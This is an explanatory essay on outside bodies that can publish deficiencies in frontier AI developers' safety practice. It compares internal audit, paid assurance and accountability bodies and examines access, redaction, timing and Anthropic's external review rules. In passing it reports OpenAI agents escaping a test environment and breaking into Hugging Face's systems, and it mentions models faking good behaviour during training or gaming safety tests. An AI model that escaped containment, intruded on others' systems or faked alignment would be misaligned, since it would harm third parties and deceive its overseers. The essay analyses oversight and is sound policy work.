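# Outside bodies with the power to publish deficiencies in AI companies' safety practice

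## What external accountability is, and how it differs from internal audit and assurance

External accountability is an arrangement in which a body outside an organisation can demand an account of the organisation's conduct, judge that account, and publish the judgement or attach consequences to it. In AI safety, the organisations are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish policies on how they test models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and monitor their use. Outsiders have difficulty telling whether staff follow these policies, because the evidence is in internal logs, meeting notes and unreleased models.

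Some outsiders see part of that evidence. An outside reviewer is any external party that examines a company's safety practice. It may find a deficiency, which is a gap between the practice and the company's own commitments, the law, or a stated standard. Permission to examine the practice does not include permission to publish the findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that developers typically grant access to non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. An accountability body is an outside party that can publish a deficiency over the company's objection, and few exist.

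### Accountability as a relation

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution. Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, compared the word to a "dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He was writing about the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to settle whether a given agency is accountable at all.

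He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the actor is the developer, and the forum might be a regulator, a court, a parliamentary committee or a review organisation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later work, divides the relation into much the same steps: explanation, then questioning and judgement, then consequences.

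Scholars have argued over whether the last step belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from just handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get results. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office can expose waste but usually cannot order an agency to stop it. Parliament reads the audit office's report and presses the minister, who presses the agency. A body without the power to fine or forbid therefore relies on publication to inform those who have it.

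Transparency alone does not meet the definition. A developer that posts a safety report on its website has informed everybody, but no particular body has the task of questioning the company about it. Bovens treats openness as only a prerequisite for accountability. He allows the obligation to be informal or even self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. But the actor must still feel bound to come forward, which is hard to reconcile with any arrangement that a company can leave once the questions become unpleasant.

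Bovens had public authorities in mind, but his definition does not require that the forum be outside the organisation or that its verdict be public. It also covers executives who answer to a board of directors that can question and replace them. A company can therefore have working internal accountability without being accountable to anyone outside it.

### Three kinds of examination

Internal audit is a check by a company's own independent unit, which reports to the board. Independent assurance is an outside firm's opinion on a company's claims, given under a contract that sets its scope and readership. In both, as in external accountability, a competent person closely examines safety practice. The three differ in who makes each decision, such as what to examine and who can read the findings.

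| | Internal audit | Independent assurance | External accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the examiner | The company; the head of audit answers to the board | The company, by contract | A law, a public authority or the body itself; in voluntary schemes the company, on terms it cannot later change alone |
| Who sets the scope | The board, on a plan that the head of audit proposes | The contract | The body, or the law behind it |
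| Who receives the findings | The board, usually through its audit committee | The board and executives; others as the contract allows | The body itself, then the public |
| Who decides on publication | The company | The company, or both parties under the contract | The body |
| Who can end the engagement | The company | Either party, as the contract allows | The body or the law; the company cannot do so alone |

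The right-hand column describes the full form, and many real arrangements have only some of its features.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer states publicly that it monitors every AI agent working inside the company. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own, such as writing and running code. An examiner compares a list of the agents that ran last month with a list of those whose activity reached the monitoring system, and finds that 5% of the agents that ran are missing from the second list. This is a clear deficiency because the company's practice falls short of its own statement.

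### Internal audit

People often use "internal audit" for any check that a company does on itself. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the term in its technical corporate governance sense, to mean a unit, separate from senior management, that evaluates whether the company's risk management, controls and governance work. The paper places internal audit in the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies have adopted. The first line is the staff who provide the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists who support and challenge them. Internal audit is the third line. It takes no part in core operations and gives the board an independent view of how well the rest is working.

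Schuett argues that non-executive directors work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that assessment, for instance whether the method behind it is flawed. In his view, this matters at frontier developers because their safety policies increasingly give the board a part in high-stakes decisions.

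Schuett expects an internal audit unit to uncover practices that do not work. The people who build a model often evaluate it as well, and a policy that calls for a costly pause when safeguards are inadequate gives everyone involved a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Internal auditors can attend meetings, interview staff and read the documents. He also expects the unit to keep the board better informed. He cites OpenAI's crisis of 2023, when directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information, though Schuett concedes that it is difficult to say what an audit unit would have changed. Finally, the unit could give whistleblowers a contact inside the company who is independent of management, so that a worried engineer need not take sensitive information outside.

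Schuett lists real drawbacks of internal audit. It slows decisions, and few people know both AI and auditing. Senior management can also informally influence a unit that is independent on paper, so Schuett wants external auditors as a complement and thinks regulation will eventually be necessary. His evidence for the benefits comes from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. In a 2024 version of the paper, he found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit unit, so he had no AI cases to study.

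Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, write that auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response), or governance, meaning who decides what and on what information. An audit of systems would reveal the unmonitored agents, because auditors would test whether logging captures the relevant activity and whether anyone acts on alerts. An audit of governance alone could easily miss them, because auditors might stop after finding a written monitoring policy with a named owner. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies but had failed to patch known vulnerabilities.

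Timing is another weakness. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, under a plan the board approves in advance, while frontier developers release major models roughly every 110 days. A team that starts running agents on a new system just after the auditors leave could go unmonitored for most of a year. Gomez and colleagues suggest unscheduled reviews of six to eight weeks for such cases, though these would produce a less thorough opinion.

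Once the auditors find the gap, they report it to the audit committee, managers connect the missing agents, and the auditors return later to check that the fix has held. An outsider is unlikely to do this as well, because internal audit has, at least by design, unrestricted access to the company's information, and its staff know how the systems work from day to day. But the false public statement stands until the company chooses to correct it. Giving the job to an outside provider, an option Gomez and colleagues consider, doesn't change this, since the provider reports to the same board. The reporting required by the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also goes no further than the board. Signatories must assign responsibility for assessing their risk management and report the results to the management body or its equivalent.

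### Independent assurance and the proposal for frontier AI auditing

The familiar example of independent assurance is the audit of a company's financial accounts. The January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues sets out a detailed plan for something comparable in AI. Some of its more than forty authors come from organisations that already assess models for developers, which gives them first-hand knowledge of the practice and a stake in its growth.

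They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that verifies developers' claims about safety and security and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. They argue that an internal audit unit is not independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself. They also insist that audits should cover the whole company. An auditor who examines only the flagship product can assess it correctly and still misjudge the company, which may also run research models, custom versions for single customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than anything it sells. The agents in the example are internal tools of this kind.

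Audits vary so much in depth that the paper grades them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level indicates how much the reader still has to take on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; access to one system, some documents, written statements by the company | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
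| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal safety documents, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, authority to examine any area | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
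| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The authors are very uncertain about the costs. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two upper levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible when they wrote. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

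In the monitoring example, whether auditors notice an unmonitored agent depends largely on the assurance level. At AAL-1 they take the company's statements mostly at face value, so the claim to monitor every agent would probably pass. At AAL-2 they would check a sample. If 5 percent of agents lack monitoring and the auditors check 20 at random, the chance that all 20 are monitored is about 36 percent (0.95^20). With 60 agents it falls to about 5 percent. These figures assume that the auditors draw from a complete list. An agent missing from the company's inventory cannot be selected, however large the sample, so Brundage and colleagues include undisclosed systems among the things an AAL-2 audit cannot detect. At AAL-3 the auditors would also track the company's use of computing power, which could reveal activity that no listed system explains.

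If the auditors do find the gap, the proposal gives the company a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, supply context and respond to preliminary conclusions, and the auditors keep a record of its response. The company could also fix problems before the results come out. The board and the relevant executives then receive the full report, as do regulators in some cases. Other employees and government bodies could see a lightly redacted version. Everyone else would get a standard public summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, which the company could publish itself with the auditor's attestation that it is fair. Arbitrators, or in time a standard-setting body, would settle disputes over redaction.

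The order of these steps matters. If the company connects the missing agents before publication, the auditor can truthfully conclude that monitoring covers every agent, and a reader of the summary may never learn that the earlier claim was false. Making the fix first is good for immediate safety, but it removes the most useful evidence for anyone deciding how far to believe the company's next claim. An auditor could refuse to vouch for a summary that glosses over the episode, but readers would notice the refusal only if they were expecting a summary. The paper also recommends that access agreements define when access may be restricted or revoked. Depending on how the parties write those conditions, a company might be able to end an unwelcome audit before anyone outside hears of it.

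Unlike internal audit, assurance makes it possible to compare developers. When auditors apply the same criteria and levels to several developers, investors, insurers and customers can compare the results, and auditors can recognise problems they have already seen elsewhere. The value of their opinions depends on their independence. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard scandals as warnings of what can happen when an auditor earns most of its revenue from a few large clients. They propose an oversight body for AI auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up after Enron, and suggest that it could run a public tracker of each developer's recent audit conclusions, updated when something material changes. The tracker, which is still only a proposal, would take part of the decision about what to publish away from the company.

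### First-, second- and third-party review

Auditors also classify reviews by the reviewer's relation to the organisation. Usually, a first-party review means that the organisation reviews itself, a second-party review means that someone with an interest in the organisation reviews it, such as a customer checking a supplier, and a third-party review means that an independent body does so. Internal audit is first-party, and independent assurance is normally third-party.

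Writers on AI define "third party" differently. Brundage and colleagues include firms that the developer hires and pays, with safeguards for their independence. Deb Raji, a researcher on algorithmic accountability, proposes a stricter definition, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), in which third-party auditors are journalists, academics, law firms and civil society groups that have no contractual relationship with the company. Schuett points out that if having a contract makes an auditor internal, even METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, would be an internal auditor of the companies that commission it.

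Neither usage determines who may publish findings. METR described its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to disclose findings to anyone outside the companies, so it rejected the word "audit" and any suggestion that it had provided meaningful oversight. The auditors Raji describes can publish what they like, but companies have shut them out and in some cases sued them, so they often lack the access they would need to find something like an unmonitored agent. A contract gives a reviewer access but tends to limit what it can publish. Raji proposes that a regulator arrange the access and an independent board certify the auditors.

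### What an accountability body adds

An accountability body examining the same 5 in 100 agents requires the company to explain how long they have been running without monitoring, what they could reach, and whether anyone knew this when the company made its public claim. After the company answers, the body judges whether the claim was accurate and decides whether to publish. It may well allow time for repairs first, and it may leave out details that would help an attacker, such as which systems lacked monitoring. The company can object and ask the body to print the objection, but it cannot stop the report. If the body publishes, customers, regulators and legislators learn of the deficiency, and any of them may impose the consequences that Bovens refers to.

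None of this makes the outside body a better examiner. An internal audit unit with standing access to the logs might have found the gap months earlier, while an outside body that visits twice a year might never find it. So an accountability body probably works best when it can demand the internal audit reports and the unredacted assurance report, and also make its own inspections. A statute can grant that power, but a law that only requires an audit may let the company withhold the report.

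A contract can also grant the power to publish, in which case assurance and accountability overlap. Two review firms might have equally good staff and equal access, and both might find the same unmonitored agents. The first firm's contract lets it publish only with the company's consent, while the second's lets it publish after giving the company thirty days to comment. Only the second firm is an accountability body, and only if the company cannot block publication by cancelling the contract before the thirty days end.

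## What makes a power to publish effective

A right to publish over a company's objection does little by itself, because it depends on other steps, any of which can fail even if the rest succeed. Suppose 5% of a developer's AI agents run without monitoring. For the public to learn this from an outside body, its reviewers must see the right logs, think to ask about internal agents, keep the finding in the report, release it while it still matters, and be willing to anger the company. Someone must then respond to the finding.

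### Access to evidence

A reviewer without access misses deficiencies or cannot prove the ones it suspects. How much access is enough depends on the task. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes experiments that trained small neural networks to audit other models. The experiments varied how far each auditor could see into the model (from its answers alone to the activity of its inner layers), how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. When the auditor had to estimate whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, extra queries and computing power helped more than a deeper view. The deeper view was decisive when the auditor had to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by large language models, only the first step into the inner layers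 was crucial.

A company can sometimes make up for restricted access by offering more queries or computing power, but probably not where it might be tampering with the evidence. Goyal and colleagues experimented only on models, though they mention documents and logs as a possible extension. A reviewer of safety practice mostly needs documents and logs, because querying a model can't reveal whether its logs reach the monitoring system.

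Lack of time also limits access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they left much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Investigators who missed the gaps might have written a confident report on partial evidence.

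### Freedom to choose the questions

The same investigation covered only seven questions, which the parties had agreed on beforehand. A reviewer with a fixed list can answer every question correctly and still miss the problem, just as an auditor confined to the flagship product would miss the internal agents. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues emerge, instead of validating methods the company has chosen.

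A company can also shape the questioning by choosing who asks and who answers. In the assessments OpenAI announced in November 2026, it often approves the individual reviewers, and it selects which staff Apollo Research, one of the evaluation organisations, may speak to. Mother Jones considers this incompatible with independence. A company can reasonably screen people who will see its trade secrets, but protecting those secrets is a weaker reason for choosing which staff they may speak to.

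Publishing refusals is a partial remedy, because readers learn what was asked even though the question may stay unanswered. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit research lab Transluce explains that it can request more access during its six-week stay and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

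### Control of the text

Companies have real reasons to want some control over a report. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But the same facts often matter for judging risk, so reviewers and companies argue over redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication. Their agreements give the company anything from complete control over redactions to none.

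| Terms | What the company can do | What readers can learn about missing matter |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Block the report or any part of it | Nothing, unless the company permits it |
| Undisclosed redaction | Remove information, while the reviewer may not say so | Nothing; the text looks complete |
| Disclosed redaction | Remove information, while the reviewer may say so and judge whether it matters | That something is missing, and whether the conclusions depended on it |
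| Defined exclusions | Remove only confidential matter of kinds fixed in advance | Which kinds of matter the report leaves out |
| Statutory publication | Object, but not stop a report that the law requires | Which exemptions the law allows |

Anthropic could veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review but less reassuring about vetoes in general, because the public tends to hear about a veto only when the company hasn't used it. Anthropic has kept the right to approve publication by some new evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest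 tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

METR and Redwood accepted limits on what they could publish when they examined OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organisations could not independently disclose any redactions. The summary still described serious flaws, but its readers cannot tell whether the full report contained worse ones.

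When redactions are disclosed, the reviewer can add a redaction statement, which publicly states whether the removed information mattered to its conclusions. METR had this right in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In a related report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR told readers that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were missing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz particularly regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether the acceleration will continue.

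Nearly every finding about a company's internal practice is "non-public information" until someone publishes it, including the figure of 5 in 100 agents. A general right to redact such information can therefore let a company remove the deficiency itself, along with the sensitive details around it. Under disclosed redaction, the reviewer could still warn that something important was missing, but could not tell the public that agents had run unmonitored. The reviewer would therefore lack the power to publish a deficiency over the company's objection.

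Defined exclusions can meet this test. Under the terms announced in October 2026 for METR's team inside Anthropic, the company cannot veto findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge these in public without revealing what they cover. Much depends on what the parties agree to exclude. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, but the agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This exclusion is clear, but it could cover the most important findings, since a company may use its most capable models internally long before it sells them.

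All these arrangements rest on agreements with the companies. A statute that requires publication would take the decision to publish away from both the company and the outside body, so the company could not bargain for better terms or cancel the contract. But a broad exemption for trade secrets in the statute could be as damaging as a general right to redact.

Readers may also be unable to check a report that has no redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal evaluation suites. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, considers this a serious weakness in such a young field. Cotra points out that the field has no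 settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the tests. Outsiders who see only a verdict cannot develop the standards that would make later verdicts reliable.

### Timing

METR's review, published in November, covered the models that Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. With a delay that long, the public may learn of a missed warning only after a newer model is in use, too late to influence how the company handled the earlier one.

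Some delay before publication is good for safety. METR and Redwood finished their pilot at OpenAI on 11 August and published on 22 October. By then OpenAI had told them that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified the fixes. Publishing a working exploit in August would have been reckless. Laws in other industries provide a remedy period, a set time for a company to correct a deficiency before the public hears of it. The deadline is essential, because a company that can postpone a report indefinitely, past a product launch or a sale of shares, effectively has a veto.

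Published findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach explicit conditions to each conclusion and withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Otherwise a company could keep quoting a favourable report about a system it has since rebuilt.

### Protection from retaliation

A reviewer with all the rights described so far may still worry that the company won't invite it back. No company had the right to approve the text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the project. It contested few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also gave every company the right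 to leave before publication without the public being told.

METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often just good editing. But readers can't tell from a redaction statement that a reviewer decided not to write something. The problem came up again after the Hugging Face incident, when METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings.

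A company can also use money to put pressure on a reviewer. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it uses model access and tokens (units of model use) that companies provide. Refusing fees therefore solves only part of the problem. A reviewer would be safer if it had a fixed term that the company could not end because of a finding, or if a public body assigned reviewers to companies.

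### A consequence

If nobody acts on a report, the company can carry on as before. Brundage and colleagues consider it critical that auditors have meaningful standards to apply and that companies have strong incentives to meet them. Neither is well established. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, includes independent evaluation but does not specify how reviewers should conduct it.

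The consequence could be a fine, but a government department could also refuse to buy from a developer with an uncorrected deficiency, or an insurer could charge it more. These penalties would have to apply to companies that refuse review as well. Otherwise a developer that admits reviewers would be penalized for every deficiency they publish, while a competitor with worse practice would have none published because it refuses review. Buyers would make this worse if they took the lack of published deficiencies as a sign of good practice.

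### What readers can infer when nothing appears

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that 20% of companies have a serious deficiency. Review detects 70% of these and produces no false findings. A detected deficiency reaches the public with probability *p*. If reviewers have examined a company and published no deficiency, the chance that it has one anyway is

0.2(1 − 0.7*p*) / [0.2(1 − 0.7*p*) + 0.8]

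The numerator of this fraction is the share of companies whose serious deficiency stays hidden, either because review missed it or because nobody published it. The denominator is that share plus the 80% of companies that have no serious deficiency. For 1,000 companies, the results are as follows.

| Probability of publication | Deficiencies published | Companies with nothing published | Deficient companies among them | Chance of a deficiency |
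|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 860 | 60 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 930 | 130 | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

Silence from reviewers who publish everything they find lowers the chance of a deficiency from 20% to 7%, but silence from reviewers who publish nothing leaves it at 20%, however good their review was. In practice, readers seldom know what share of findings reviewers publish. A reader who assumes that reviewers publish everything, when they publish only one finding in five, will put the chance at 7% instead of about 18%.

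In the formula, only the product of the detection and publication rates matters. A reviewer who detects 35% of deficiencies and publishes them all leaves readers with the same 14% as one who detects 70% and publishes half. If either rate is close to zero, raising the other hardly helps.

The calculation assumes that grave and lesser findings are equally likely to be published. This is optimistic, since a company has most reason to withhold the gravest. Suppose that 100 of the 200 deficient companies have a grave deficiency and the other 100 a lesser one. Review detects 70 of each, but 63 of the lesser findings reach the public and only 7 of the grave ones. Half of all detected deficiencies still become public, so a company with nothing published still has a 14% chance of having a serious deficiency of either kind. But of the 930 companies with nothing published, 93 have a grave deficiency.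 That is 10%, the same share as among all companies before the review. If publication did not depend on gravity, the share would be 7%.

So a reader who sees no bad news learns something about lesser problems but nothing about grave ones. If the companies withheld all the grave findings, seeing no bad news would be a slightly bad sign. The published findings would also mislead, since nine in ten would concern lesser deficiencies, although half of the deficient companies have grave ones.

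### When refusal counts against the company

Readers may be able to infer more if they can see which companies refuse to disclose information. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. They concluded that, under certain conditions, these sellers will disclose what they know even if no law requires it. This result is known as unravelling.

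Suppose reviewers have examined five companies and found 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 deficiencies. Each company can publish its report or keep it private, but cannot falsify it. If all of them keep their reports private, the public expects the average, 2, from each. The companies with 0 and 1 look worse than they are, so they publish. The remaining three average 3, which gives the company with 2 a reason to publish. The last two then average 3.5, so the company with 3 publishes as well. Only the company with 4 is left, and the public can infer its result from its silence.

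AI companies in this position would gain little from a veto, because using it would look as bad as the worst possible report. But the conditions that would put them in this position are hard to meet.

Readers must know that the report exists. Suppose five reviewed companies have 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 deficiencies, and each can choose whether to publish its report. Another five companies have the same spread of deficiencies but have not been reviewed, and the public can't tell them from reviewed companies that stay silent. The reviewed companies with 0, 1 and 2 deficiencies still publish, which leaves seven companies with an average of about 2.4. The reviewed companies with 3 and 4 deficiencies look better if they stay silent, so they don't publish. Confidential reviews and silent exits have this effect. A public register of every review that begins would help to restore the pressure to publish,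 even if it gave reviewers no new right over the text.

Whatever a company discloses must also be true. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that its result depends on fraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. An honest reviewer can also keep disclosures truthful, but undisclosed redaction undermines this, because a company can remove the worst finding and present the rest as the full report.

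For a power to publish to be effective, disclosure must cause no harm beyond embarrassment. AI does not meet this condition, because a detailed report may help attackers or competitors. When a company with good safety practice has a legitimate reason to withhold something, a company with bad practice can give the same reason. A reviewer who has seen the unredacted report can help distinguish the two companies. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the publicly stated reasons for them.

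The unravelling argument also assumes that everyone agrees on which news is good. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers firms that are uncertain of their audience's preferences. A frontier developer may well be in that position. A report that its model is dangerously good at finding security flaws might alarm regulators and impress investors, while a report that it delayed a release for safety might reassure regulators and disappoint investors. If the company cannot predict which reaction will prevail, it may prefer to publish neither report, so readers cannot assume that its silence indicates poor safety.

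Finally, the public's opinion has to matter to the company. In the example with five companies, the one with no deficiencies publishes first because it gains from being known as safe. If customers and investors would treat it the same either way, it has no reason to publish, and the others can stay silent without looking worse.

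## Outside review of a company's own risk report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report in which it describes the dangers of its models and its safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets rules for outsiders to review these reports and publish their criticism. The policy requires outside review only in a narrow set of cases. For two of METR's reviews in 2026, Anthropic kept a veto over publication that the policy's current rules would not give it.

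Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's experts draft the risk report and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They send the approved report to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. An outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust, after the executives have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, but it has not committed to this.

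### From choosing the reviewer to publication

Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and must know how such tests can mislead, for instance when a model fakes good behaviour during training. The reviewing organisation, the people who conduct the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people conducting the review and their superiors also must not have a family or romantic relationship, or share a home, with anyone at the company.

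Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reason to be candid. Its example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on continued work with AI companies. That description is narrow, since a consultancy that earned half its income from AI companies would not fit it. METR is in a stronger position because it charges no fees for its risk assessments, though it still depends on companies for access. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

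The reviewer's copy of the report omits only what the law forbids Anthropic to share, or what it must withhold to keep a legal right, such as the right to treat information as confidential. Anthropic expects such omissions to be uncommon and rules out withholding something merely because it is sensitive. It may divide the report among several reviewers, as long as each section goes to at least one of them. This is sensible because few people understand both biological weapons and AI monitoring, but it may mean that no outsider reads the whole argument.

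Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days of receipt and expects to spend some time answering questions. The policy gives the reviewer no right to inspect logs, interview staff or test models, so the review tests the company's reasoning better than its practice. Suppose again that a developer fails to monitor 5% of its AI agents. The reviewer would read the company's claim to monitor all of them and might ask how it knows, but would have to rely on the answer.

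The review must cover eight matters. Four concern the report itself: whether it contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, where the reviewer disagrees with its key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. The other four concern the redactions in the public version: their general nature and scope, how sound Anthropic's stated reasons for them are, whether they fairly balance the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them bears on a disagreement with the company. Unlike an ordinary redaction statement, the review can also include an objection that the company removed too much.

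Anthropic asks the reviewer to put all of this in a public document. The reviewer can publish anything except confidential information, such as intellectual property, national security matters, or a model's architecture, cost or size, and can even include complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. A reviewer who somehow learned about the unmonitored agents would have a good argument for publishing the figure, because it resembles none of these examples of confidential information. But they are only examples. The reviewer falls short of being an accountability body only because Anthropic has not specified who would settle a dispute over what is confidential, or what would happen if Anthropic ended the engagement early.

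### When the policy requires a review

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if it causes "dramatic acceleration". This means that AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

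The doubling refers to the rate of progress, not to researchers' productivity. Suppose a developer normally triples its computing power in a year and also triples what it gets out of each unit, a ninefold gain. At double speed, it would make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because doubling one input doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

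A report is significantly redacted if it lacks information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, and readers therefore can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. Any one of four parties can judge whether a report is significantly redacted, but only Anthropic can judge whether a model is highly capable.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a model is "highly capable" | Anthropic |
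| Whether a report is "significantly redacted" | The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust |
| Whether to review a report that does not meet both conditions | Anthropic, or the Trust by request |
| Who reviews it | Anthropic, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval |
| What is too confidential to publish | Not specified |
| Whether to amend the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Trust |

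*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar. It also suits some dangers poorly, because a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon long before it could replace Anthropic's researchers. If Anthropic redacted most of its reasoning about biological weapons at that stage, the policy would not require a review, because the only capability threshold for requiring one concerns AI research.

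The Trust could fill this gap. On 29 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) gave it the power to request an external review of all or part of a risk report and to approve reviewers, as well as a right to regular briefings. But the review may be public or private, and the public would learn nothing from a private one. The trustees could still act on a private review, for example when they next elect a director, but it would then be more like internal audit than external accountability.

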